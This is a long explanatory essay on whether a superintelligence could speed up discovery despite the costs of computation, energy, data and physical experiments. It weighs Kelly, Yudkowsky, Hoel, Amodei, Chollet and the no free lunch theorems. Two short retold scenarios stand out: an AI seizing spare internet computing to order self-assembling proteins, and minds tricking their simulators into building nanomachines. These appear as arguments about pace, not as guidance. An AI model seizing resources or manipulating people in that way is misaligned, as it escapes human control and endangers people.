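# Does superintelligence escape the costs of mental and physical work?

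## What the claim says and what would count against it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who think such a system is possible disagree about how fast it could make discoveries. Some argue that any mind, however capable, must still search, compute, gather data, run experiments and build things to make discoveries, and that all of this takes time. Others reply that much faster or better thinking would cut most of this work and time and change the pace of science.

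People disagree about how much sooner a machine that thought a million times faster than a person would find a cure for a disease, and how much sooner it would prove a theorem.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a mind running at a million times human speed would get through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024) reproduces the passage. At that speed, a proof that needs thirty years of a mathematician's working time, about 60,000 hours, would take under four minutes.

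Developing a cure would speed up far less. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with five spent on thinking and five on waiting for cells to grow, animals to age and patients to respond. A machine that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in under three minutes, but the waiting would still take five years, so the project would go only about twice as fast.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share $p$ of a project's time, and thinking becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes

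$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times faster. However large $s$ grows, the result never passes $1/(1-p)$, which is 2 when half the time is thinking and 10 when nine tenths of it is. The formula leaves open which part of the work is the slow part. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it the other way round: routine laboratory and computing work makes up 90 percent of science and speeds up, while a remaining 10 percent of insight, which has to come one step after another, does not. The cap is again about tenfold. The formula also treats the waiting time as fixed, and a better thinker might need fewer experiments. Much of the dispute turns on that possibility.

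### Four costs of a discovery

The theorem and the cure use up different things, though both need computation and search, which means going through possibilities until one holds up. People usually call the resource compute, or computing power, and measure it either as hardware or as the number of operations performed. Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Because these models do much of their reasoning by writing, the number of tokens roughly measures how much thinking a model has done. Many current systems run as agents, in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a code runner. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, points out that every model call and simulation still uses resources, so an agent has to choose what to use its next token for.

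Second, a superintelligence needs energy, because computers run on electricity. Engineers can reduce the amount it uses but not to zero, because, as Amodei notes in *Machines of Loving Grace*, physics sets a minimum energy for each bit of information a computer erases.

The next cost is data and experiments. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose among them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Building the accelerator belongs to the last cost, physical execution, which also includes preparing specimens, synthesizing materials and manufacturing chips.

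A cure needs all four, but a proof needs only compute and energy. Mathematicians can even have a computer verify every step of a proof by writing it in the programming language Lean.

Two of the limits Amodei lists do not fit among these costs. Laws and habits slow the testing and use of a discovery, but people can change them. Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, cannot be predicted far ahead, almost regardless of how much work goes into the prediction.

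Which cost matters most depends on the bottleneck, the input or step that limits the overall result no matter how much the others improve. In Amodei's example, an air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Bottlenecks can also change over time. Amodei expects the outside world to greatly limit powerful AI at first, and AI to find ways around many of the obstacles later, for instance by developing a test in a dish to replace one in live animals.

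### Faster, better, more numerous

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, defines the term as a general intelligence far ahead of the most capable humans "in every significant cognitive domain". The book distinguishes three forms, which are summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

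These forms help with different kinds of work. Speed shortens a long chain of reasoning but not the two weeks a cell culture needs. Numbers help when a task splits into parts that can be done at the same time. A thousand copies could plan a thousand experiments at once, but running them all at once would require enough laboratories. Quality has the best chance of reducing the need for experiments, because a better judge of hypotheses wastes fewer tests. A real system would probably combine all three, and according to the guide's summary, Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others.

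Some recent definitions are more demanding. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They write that even this system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

### Good's intelligence explosion

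People most often raise the costs of thinking as an objection to an idea of the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the original machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

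This argument doesn't specify how long a round of improvement takes. Bostrom's 2009 essay describes a scenario in which the whole process lasts weeks or hours, and calls human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. If so, abundant brain power would remove the main limit on progress. Ord (2026) is more cautious in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which considers rounds lasting from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips. Ord thinks it very unlikely that these times can fall to zero. Kevin Kelly had already taken the objection much further in the essay *Thinkism*, which blames the idea of a sudden explosion on "a confusion between intelligence and work", and Erik Hoel later added an argument from trade-offs between mental skills.

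### Three claims that people run together

The objection contains three separate claims.

- *The cost claim*: every discovery uses up some computation, energy, data or physical work, whoever makes it.
- *The pace claim*: these costs are large enough to keep even a superintelligence's discoveries near the pace people are used to.
- *The diminishing-returns claim*: each further gain in intelligence achieves less than the one before.

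The cost claim is close to a truism. The electricity bill for any research computer supports it, and only a discovery that used no computation, no data and no work would refute it. It is hard to say what such a discovery would look like. A system that finds a forgotten answer in an old journal comes nearest, but someone had to work out that answer earlier. It is more useful to ask how large the costs are, and they can be large even without a laboratory. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes one theoretical result as "fairly capital-intensive" because of the computing behind it.

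Mathematics also shows how the cost claim can be true while the pace claim is false. DeBardeleben reports that an OpenAI model, given about 4,000 open problems, produced 372 families of results, and that an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by the company's ChatGPT Pro. Each result still took machine time, but the pace was far faster than that at which mathematicians used to settle open problems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold drop each year, a billion-dollar run would cost about a quarter of a million dollars six years later.

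The pace claim needs a number before anyone can test it, and its defenders seldom give one. A doubling of speed seems compatible with "near the pace people are used to", but a hundredfold gain does not. At around tenfold, the two sides could argue over what "near" means. Amodei accepts every cost described above, yet *The Novelty Bottleneck* reports that he expects a century of biological progress in five to ten years.

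The best evidence for the pace claim would be a field where thinking now takes far less time and effort but the time from question to confirmed answer has hardly changed. Evidence against it would be a field with slow experiments where that time has fallen sharply anyway, because researchers chose experiments better and needed fewer, or because someone invented a quicker test. Discoveries that could have been made earlier also count against it. Amodei observes that biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. If the necessary facts were available all that time, the delay came from a lack of insight.

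In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026), a researcher at Pfizer, simulated agents that pick hypotheses and test them one at a time. Intelligence is the probability $\beta$ that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, and a test takes equally long for every agent in the same setting. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in a "physical" setting, against 9.4 in a "digital" one. This gap is weak support for the pace claim, because it mostly restates Luuk's assumption that physical tests last a hundred times longer. Within the physical setting, an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ finished 8.9 times sooner than one with $\beta = 0.1$ because it wasted fewer tests. In this model, then, intelligence greatly speeds up discovery but cannot reduce the time below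 a fixed minimum. The model cannot show whether a more intelligent agent would find quicker tests, because intelligence has no effect on how long a test takes.

Raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 made Luuk's agents at most 12 percent faster, which fits the diminishing-returns claim. Other tasks have increasing returns. In a 100-step proof that fails if any step is wrong, a reasoner who gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds about 3 times in 100,000. At 95 percent per step, the success rate is 0.6 percent, and at 99 percent it is 37 percent. The second increase in reliability is slightly smaller than the first but adds about sixty times as much to the success rate, even though every attempt uses the same compute. (A checker that catches errors along the way would soften the effect.) The diminishing-returns claim is therefore false for this task, although the cost claim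 is true.

The diminishing-returns claim is the hardest of the three to test because whether returns diminish depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord's example is chess. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by odds. When measured by expected score, the gains shrink as a program pulls ahead. If a program starts level with its opponent and gains 400 points three times, its expected score rises from 50 percent to 91, then 99, then 99.9 percent.

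This weakens some of the published evidence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues for diminishing returns by citing MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, where yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. Scores on that exam cannot pass 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top, regardless of how their abilities were changing. The comparison with spending also measures the return on research effort, which is a different quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how that return falls as researchers use up the easy ideas. It can fall even while each gain in intelligence achieves as much as before.

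A sounder argument for the claim starts from irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no reasoner could remove with the data available. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that many practical problems contain so much of it that extra reasoning ability soon stops helping. One can test this in each field with an outcome that matters and has no built-in ceiling, such as the number of working drugs per year, and a scale of intelligence fixed beforehand without reference to that outcome. The claim holds for a field if equal steps up the scale bring smaller and smaller improvements, and fails if the improvements stay level or grow.

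### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what no system could do and what follows from a set of assumptions, but it rarely shows how large an effect is. In the economic model of research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), the speed-up in any field depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The benefit of a further small gain in machine intelligence declines as intelligence rises, but grows as machines take over more of the tasks. Only measurement can show which effect is larger in a given field.

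Controlled tests can isolate a cause. An experimenter can give one model the same problems with increasing amounts of thinking time and measure how its score changes, while staff, budget and data stay the same. But such tests tend to use short, tidy tasks with answers that someone can check, and they cover only existing systems, none of which meets the standard that Genewein and colleagues set.

Records of AI at work cover real problems and include real delays, but they also reflect everything else that changed at the same time. DeBardeleben cites a public table with 126 entries for the largest known networks of certain kinds. Finding these networks is a purely computational problem. Contributors replaced records 192 times in 80 of the entries between January and October 7, 2026, just as AI-assisted search arrived. DeBardeleben cautions that the older records are incomplete and that the timing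 does not prove AI was the cause. Forecasting from such records is even harder because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, AI speeds research up while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. The long-run outcome depends on the gap between these two rates, which is hard to measure in the early years.

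## The argument that thinking cannot replace work, and the replies to it

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published the essay *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium, in September 2008. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. He saw nothing to stop people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and thought a smarter one might well appear before 2045. But he did not expect it to change much the day after it arrived.

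Kelly was attacking a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, spends a few more hours learning to design proteins, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. In this story, no experiment fails and the only wait is for the delivery.

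### Kelly's argument step by step

The reasoning in The Technium comes down to four premises.

1. Nobody yet has the facts needed to stop ageing or cure cancer, so even a mind that had read the whole scientific literature could not find the answer by thinking about it.
2. Only experiments can supply those facts. Thinking about what the data might be does not produce the data.
3. Experiments take as long as their subjects take. A cell's metabolism runs at its own speed, and physicists who want to know what subatomic particles do have to build a collider first.
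4. Simulations do not remove the wait, because researchers still have to test a simulated cell against a real one, at the real one's pace.

Kelly concludes that the outside world will often determine how fast discoveries are made. He tells readers not to worry in their lifetimes about the Singularity, the sudden burst of progress that some writers expect from self-improving AI.

The second premise applies the cost claim to experimental science, and it is hard to fault. The first is weaker, because nobody knows how many of the necessary facts are missing. Biologists had what they needed for CRISPR gene editing long before anyone thought of it. Kelly also goes too far when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. Albert Einstein worked out special relativity as a patent clerk, from results other physicists already had. The third premise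 is true of any single experiment, but it leaves open how many experiments a cure needs.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a cure for ageing will not arrive in two days, which is a weaker conclusion than Kelly's. Kelly himself hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly. He never estimates how many experiments remain or how long they would take, so his premises are compatible with a cure in five years or in two hundred.

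In a shorter essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that imagination and persistence often matter more than raw intelligence in science, as when someone repeats an experiment until it works. The need for persistence is a weak argument against machines, since a computer can repeat a procedure ten thousand times without getting bored, though data and experience are harder for it to get.

In April 2017, Kelly published a longer essay on superhuman AI, which adds an argument about the cost of copying human thought. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. Real computers have neither, so Kelly expects that only something very like brain tissue could think like a human at human speed, and that growing it would cost more than having a child. Kelly may be right about copying brains, but AI developers have not needed to copy them. A language model,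 for example, can write a working program without reproducing a programmer's thought process.

He also strengthens the point about simulations by noting that they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Kelly grants that simulations can still pick out the most promising experiments. How much more they can do depends on how much they can safely leave out. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring nearly everything about the Earth and Moon except their masses, shapes and motions. Nobody has a comparably short list of what matters in a cell, and making one would itself take experiments.

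Kelly also argues in the 2017 essay that inventing a smarter mind takes data and trial and error, as inventing a drug does, so AI cannot improve itself by thought alone. He adds that intelligence must be finite because every other physical quantity seems to be, and asks what evidence there is "that the limit is not us".

### Fewer, better and parallel experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's first essay, concedes that science needs physical experiments but disputes that their number and speed are fixed. It lists four ways to get results sooner: run each experiment faster, learn more from each one, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones.

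Choosing tests well could save years of work. Suppose a biologist has 1,000 possible explanations for a disease, exactly one of which is right, and every test takes two weeks. Checking the explanations one by one takes about 500 tests on average, or 19 years. If each test instead rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten tests are enough, which takes 20 weeks. The biologist might also be able to plan all ten in advance, by numbering the explanations in binary and having each test determine one digit. The tests could then run at the same time and give the answer in two weeks.

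All of Kelly's premises are true in this example. The facts come only from experiments, and nobody has made the cells grow faster. Yet the search takes one five-hundredth of the time. It still cannot take less than two weeks, the length of a single test, and for a study of human ageing that minimum could be decades. In real experiments, the results are also noisy, the right explanation may not be on the list, and there may be no test that splits the list in half.

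Laboratories already do some of this. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and raises the possibility of warehouses full of such machines. It also suggests shrinking experiments, such as by dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of weights from a tower. Researchers also have to check a model only once before reusing it. Engineers once learned about bridges by building them, but now they mostly calculate, because earlier tests have already supported the laws they use. This is a good answer to Kelly's fourth premise wherever the same laws apply from one case to the next.

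The historical evidence in *Think Twice* is more mixed. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to reveal cells came only in the seventeenth century. Such cases suggest that people can have everything they need for a discovery and still not make it for centuries. They don't show how common this is, because anyone looking for late discoveries will find them. Galileo found the moons of Jupiter within about two years of the telescope's invention, so the lack of a telescope had been holding up that discovery.

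*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers appeared within six years, and guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. That guess is generous, because engineers had started on several of these earlier. The paper attributes the speedup to more money, more scientists, harder work and better collaboration. A superintelligence that could copy itself would have plenty of researchers, but it would still have to acquire factories and test ranges. The war is evidence that a large effort can beat the usual pace severalfold, but it is little evidence for or against hundredfold gains.

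### How much a mind can learn from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had already questioned how much data a good reasoner needs in *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, with each change carrying one bit of a message. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, then starts again ten years later.

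From a few such blocks of data, physicists work out that they are seeing pictures of another world with five spatial dimensions, and they infer most of its laws of motion. The senders turn out to be aliens who are not very intelligent, and humanity is probably living in a simulation on their computer. People study the aliens' psychology, break into their network and trick one of them into mixing some vials, which starts the production of tiny machines. All this takes half a billion years for humanity, which the aliens experience as three days.

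Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame. He accepts that one bit of data can, on average, rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But that limit still allows twenty perfectly informative bits to single out one possibility in a million. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear that something is bounded, they assume the bound is near what they are used to, although a bound can be as high as the power of a supernova.

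The story is a weaker reply to Kelly than it seems. Its humans think about sixty billion times faster than the aliens, while Bostrom's fast mind was only a million times faster than a person, yet they still have to wait for each block of data. They learn much of the aliens' physics by reading about the aliens' experiments, and they need an alien to mix the vials. Yudkowsky also simply assumes that the machines assemble themselves quickly and work the first time, which the three-day schedule requires.

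*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines what video of a falling apple would actually show. Once twenty frames have shown a steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. The frames also don't show the attraction between everyday objects, which is too weak to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. On video, two apples fall side by side without drawing together, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage that kept out air currents to measure such a force. The essay opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, and titotal later reveals that both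 are computer graphics made without using any law of gravity.

One commenter replied that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory if one counts only the work of writing down the equations, not of solving them. A superintelligence would then have reason to consider both. Much of this disagreement disappears because Yudkowsky and titotal are addressing different steps: Yudkowsky claims that the right theory would be on the list of candidates, and titotal asks what would move it to the top. Thought alone can put a theory on the list, but physicists needed precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the sun to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. A superintelligence would need similar measurements.

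People can sometimes learn a lot from very little data. *Think Twice* cites a study in which half of the participants recognized Napoleon in a portrait of only 42 pixels, about 168 bits of information. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like. A mind that has already learned the relevant patterns can infer a lot from a little new data, but somebody had to collect the data behind those patterns. An AI that has read the scientific literature has this advantage on well-studied questions, but much less on the parts of cell biology that nobody has measured.

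### Hoel's no free lunch principle

In 2017 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel offered a different objection. If it is right, superintelligence is impossible, so its speed doesn't matter. Hoel's no free lunch principle holds that a mind gets better at some tasks only by getting worse at others. The name comes from a theorem that no search method beats the rest when results are averaged over every possible problem. Hoel treats the theorem as one example of a broader pattern in evolution, learning and engineering. He does not rely on it directly, because the real world does not contain every possible problem in equal measure.

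Hoel's main argument is an analogy with an imaginary organism that is better suited to every environment than any creature now living there. It would have to stand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution could never produce such an organism, because a change that helps in one environment tends to hurt in others. Hoel thinks minds are limited in the same way, so no single brain or network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, tell a funny story and factor enormous numbers. A generalist that did fairly well at everything would lose each job to a specialist that had given up its other skills. He also pointed to programs that play computer games, none of which did well across a whole set of fairly similar games.

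Kaura, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, replies that the limits on human intelligence mostly come from having a body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal of an animal that walks upright, and neurons in the human cortex are already close to the size below which they would fire at random. Evolution also selected people for reproducing in social groups, where a likeable person can rely on the intelligence of others. If skills do trade off, as Hoel's principle holds, that favours a machine built for science, because it can give up abilities that people need, such as digesting food, fighting infections and keeping friends.

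Kaura adds that human mental abilities tend to rise and fall together. People who are good at one kind of mental task are usually good at others, and savants, who combine one extraordinary skill with severe weaknesses, are exceptions. This is awkward for Hoel, but a correlation between people does not rule out trade-offs within each of them. Rich families tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, though every family has to choose how to divide its money. In the same way, suppose that a mind divides resources $R$, such as energy or memory, among $n$ skills:

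$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n = R$$

Hoel is right if $R$ is fixed, because giving more to one skill leaves less for the others. But if $R$ grows, every skill can improve at once. Evolution could not easily give people a much larger $R$, while AI companies can increase it by buying more computers.

A machine may also avoid some trade-offs by switching between ways of thinking. If a very good memory gets in the way of creativity, a person cannot change the balance between the two. Kaura suggests that software could strengthen its memory for one task and weaken it for the next. This is speculative about how future systems will work, but it shows that a trade-off at one moment need not be permanent.

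Kaura thinks that human civilization comes close to being an organism that thrives everywhere. Tardigrades, which are tiny animals, survive conditions that kill almost anything else, but humans could clear them from a square kilometre if they wanted to, which tardigrades could not do to humans. Humans live almost everywhere on Earth because they make clothes, ships and heating, and such tools give a generalist the strengths of a specialist without changing its body.

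Kelly asks whether people might already be at the limit of intelligence. Kaura accepts that intelligence is finite and that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that neither fact puts the limit near humans. The width of the human pelvis helped set the size of the human brain, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if a brain of that size had about the most intelligence any physical system could have. Kaura mostly doesn't challenge Kelly's argument about experiments, and grants that getting and processing materials could be the main constraint on a young superintelligence.

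### What general-purpose models have changed

In a note he later added to his essay, Hoel concedes that single AI agents now do very well across several tasks, and he expects AI with human-level general abilities within his lifetime. He still believes that true superintelligence is impossible.

The concession undermines more of the argument than Hoel acknowledges. When he wrote, programs for translating, writing software and proving theorems were mostly separate systems, and the last two could do little on their own. A single language model now does all three far better than those programs did. As developers trained larger models on more data, many skills improved together, as one would expect when $R$ grows. So a gain in one skill does not always require a loss in another. Hoel generalized to all systems from the game-playing programs of 2017, which showed only what small systems could do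 at the time.

Parts of the argument hold. Within a model of fixed size, skills can still compete for capacity, and no system will ever be the best possible at every task. Specialists also keep an advantage on narrow jobs, especially in energy use. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers with a tiny fraction of the energy a language model would need. But a language model can call a calculator or run a chess engine, so the generalist can gain the specialist's advantage.

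That last point matters less than it seems, because a superintelligence only has to be far better than people, not the best possible. In a public argument in December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the idea of general intelligence. According to The Decoder, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize somewhat, but called brains extremely general. On this view, Hoel's principle rules out a universal mind, which few people expect anyone to build.

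### Amodei's limiting factors

With Hoel's objection weakened, Kelly's is the more serious one, and Amodei accepts much of it. In a 2024 essay, he rejects two extreme positions. The first is that a superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He thinks hardware and experiments take too long for that. The second is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, though he notes that the writers Tyler Cowen and Matthew Yglesias have raised it as a serious concern without fully believing it.

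Amodei borrows an idea from economics to describe what lies in between. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to output if everything else stayed the same. He proposes asking how much, and how soon, more intelligence would help with a given task, and he lists five factors that limit the benefit.

| Limiting factor | Example | How intelligence might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
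| Speed of the outside world | Cells take days or weeks to grow, and one experiment often has to wait for the last | Invent quicker methods |
| Need for data | Too few accelerator results to choose between theories in physics | Build new instruments sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system | Hardly at all |
| Human constraints | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or make some trials unnecessary |
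| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

This list is more useful than Kelly's general warning because it separates the limits that intelligence can loosen from those it cannot. It also allows for fields such as mathematics, where few of the five factors apply.

Amodei makes his boldest claim about biology, the field Kelly chose to show the limits of thinking. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing or a better microscope, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that having many more talented, creative researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of them, which he takes as a sign that skill matters. Many started as small side projects with little money. Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue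 many at once.

These are reasonable grounds for thinking that insight is scarce in biology, but they do not establish the number ten. A scientist who makes one great discovery also gets a better laboratory and better students, which would help to explain the next one. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues as before, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast, and a century's worth takes about 18 years. Amodei's forecast of five to ten years therefore depends on the rest of biology speeding up as well, which he expects because he thinks that most other advances follow from the major ones.

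Amodei is more cautious about AI that builds better AI. He thinks this will probably happen, but with a smaller effect than many people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will increasingly limit scientific progress.

### Chollet's ceiling and Smith's answer

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed ARC, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, gave skeptics a newer argument in March 2026. He defines intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. Such a ratio has a best possible value, so he thinks people are wrong to picture intelligence as something like height, which can always increase. He compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", because polishing a nearly round ball changes little. He thinks smart people are already fairly close to the optimum. Machines will also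 have faster processing, larger memories and perfect recall, but he argues that people can get most of those benefits from tools such as computers and notebooks.

This form of the diminishing-returns claim allows a rough calculation. If the best human minds reach 80 percent of the optimum, a perfect mind would learn only 1.25 times as much from the same experience. If they reach 1 percent, it would learn 100 times as much. The result depends on that percentage, which nobody has measured. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a 2026 reply to Chollet, Towell cites people's scores of about 85 percent on ARC as support for Chollet. But people designed that test around things that people do well, so a high score does not show how close they are to the optimum.

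Towell's main objection is about memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person reading it can think about only around seven of them at a time. That person would miss a pattern that involves all 500 at once and doesn't show up in any group of seven. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, a problem in which thousands of parts can affect one another. Biologists had tried for decades to make such predictions reliably, with the help of supercomputers. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built, and that people can now use it to predict protein shapes. But that answer would concede a lot, because if the tools that extend human thinking include AI systems, a limit on unaided human intelligence is little evidence of what AI can add.

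The economist Noah Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously. He had suggested something similar a year earlier, when he remarked that a great mathematician is superhuman at mathematics but no better than other smart people at choosing a place for lunch. Some questions may not have much better answers, because of irreducible error. But Smith argued in 2026 that AI could transform the economy even if no machine ever becomes much smarter than the smartest humans.

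The first reason is copying. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, whereas a company can build another data centre and run more AI agents in it. In terms of Chollet's ratio, how much a civilization learns in a year depends on two things:

$$\text{knowledge gained per year} = \text{efficiency} \times \text{experience per year}$$

Chollet's ceiling applies only to intelligence, not to knowledge. A thousand copies, each studying something different, could gain up to a thousand times as much knowledge as one, without any of them becoming more intelligent. Kelly's argument still applies where the experience has to come from slow experiments, since copying a mind does not copy the laboratory. Together, Chollet and Kelly make a better case for the pace claim than either does alone, because Chollet describes a limit on what a mind can get out of its data and Kelly describes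 a limit on how fast the data arrives. Kelly's limit is much weaker where the data already exists or a computer can generate it.

Smith also stresses speed and memory. An AI system can take in readings from thousands of sensors in a factory and continuously suggest small improvements, including to skills that no employee could fully explain. It might also find what Smith calls cloud laws, regularities too complicated for one person to grasp or teach to another. In his example, linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer converse, with little success. Language models then learned to converse from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith wonders whether economies, turbulent air and plasmas have regularities of the same kind. This is still a guess, and checking it would take a great deal of data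 too.

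## What mathematics and physics rule out for any thinking machine

Hoel and Chollet argue from analogies that intelligence has limits, and nobody has measured how close people are to those limits. Mathematicians and physicists have proved other limits that hold for every possible machine. Four topics come up often in arguments about superintelligence: the no free lunch theorem, the difficulty of large searches, chaos, and the energy that computing uses. These limits support the pace claim only if they take effect near human ability. Most take effect far above it, though the limit on forecasting may be an exception.

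### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied methods that search a finite set of points for the one with the best value, such as the cheapest route or the strongest alloy. A problem is a function $f$ that gives every point a value. The searcher knows nothing about $f$ except the values of the points already tried, and uses those to choose the next one. Write $a$ for a search method and $d_m$ for the list of values it has found after trying $m$ different points. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

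$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible problem. All methods therefore have the same average performance, and the cleverest does no better than picking points at random.

The smallest interesting case has two points, A and B, each worth 0 or 1, which makes four possible problems. One searcher tries A first and another tries B first. Each succeeds if its first try finds a 1.

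| Value at A | Value at B | Trying A first | Trying B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| 0 | 1 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 1 | 0 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 1 | 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Both searchers succeed in two of the four cases. They also do equally well with more points, because when every problem is equally likely, the values a searcher has seen carry no information about the rest. A method that always moves downhill therefore finds peaks as often as one that moves uphill.

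The tie breaks when some problems are more likely than others. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 in 40 percent of cases, the reverse is true in 10 percent, and the other two problems come up 25 percent of the time each. Trying A first then succeeds 65 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for trying B first.

Uneven odds don't always have this effect. If both points are worth 1 in 70 percent of cases and the other three problems share the rest equally, both searchers succeed 80 percent of the time. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint showed that all methods tie if and only if problems that contain the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely.

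Real problems rarely meet this condition. If the heights on a map of a mountain range were shuffled at random, the map would contain the same values but look like no real landscape, because places a metre apart almost never differ in height by a kilometre. Igel and Toussaint proved that a limit of this kind on steepness is enough to break the tie between search methods. They also calculated that if someone picked the probabilities of all the problems at random, the chance of meeting the condition would be zero. This argument is weaker because, as *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) points out, nobody picks the probabilities of real problems at random.

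Real data doesn't fit the no free lunch theorem's assumption that every string of bits is equally likely. Under that assumption, at most one string in 512 could be shortened by even ten bits, and the world would look like static. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measured how far computers can compress real datasets and found that the datasets shrink a great deal. The researchers also turned tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks learned real patterns, although the images looked nothing like photographs. A preference for simple patterns seems to help with almost everything people want to predict, which is one reason a single general-purpose model can be good at so many tasks.

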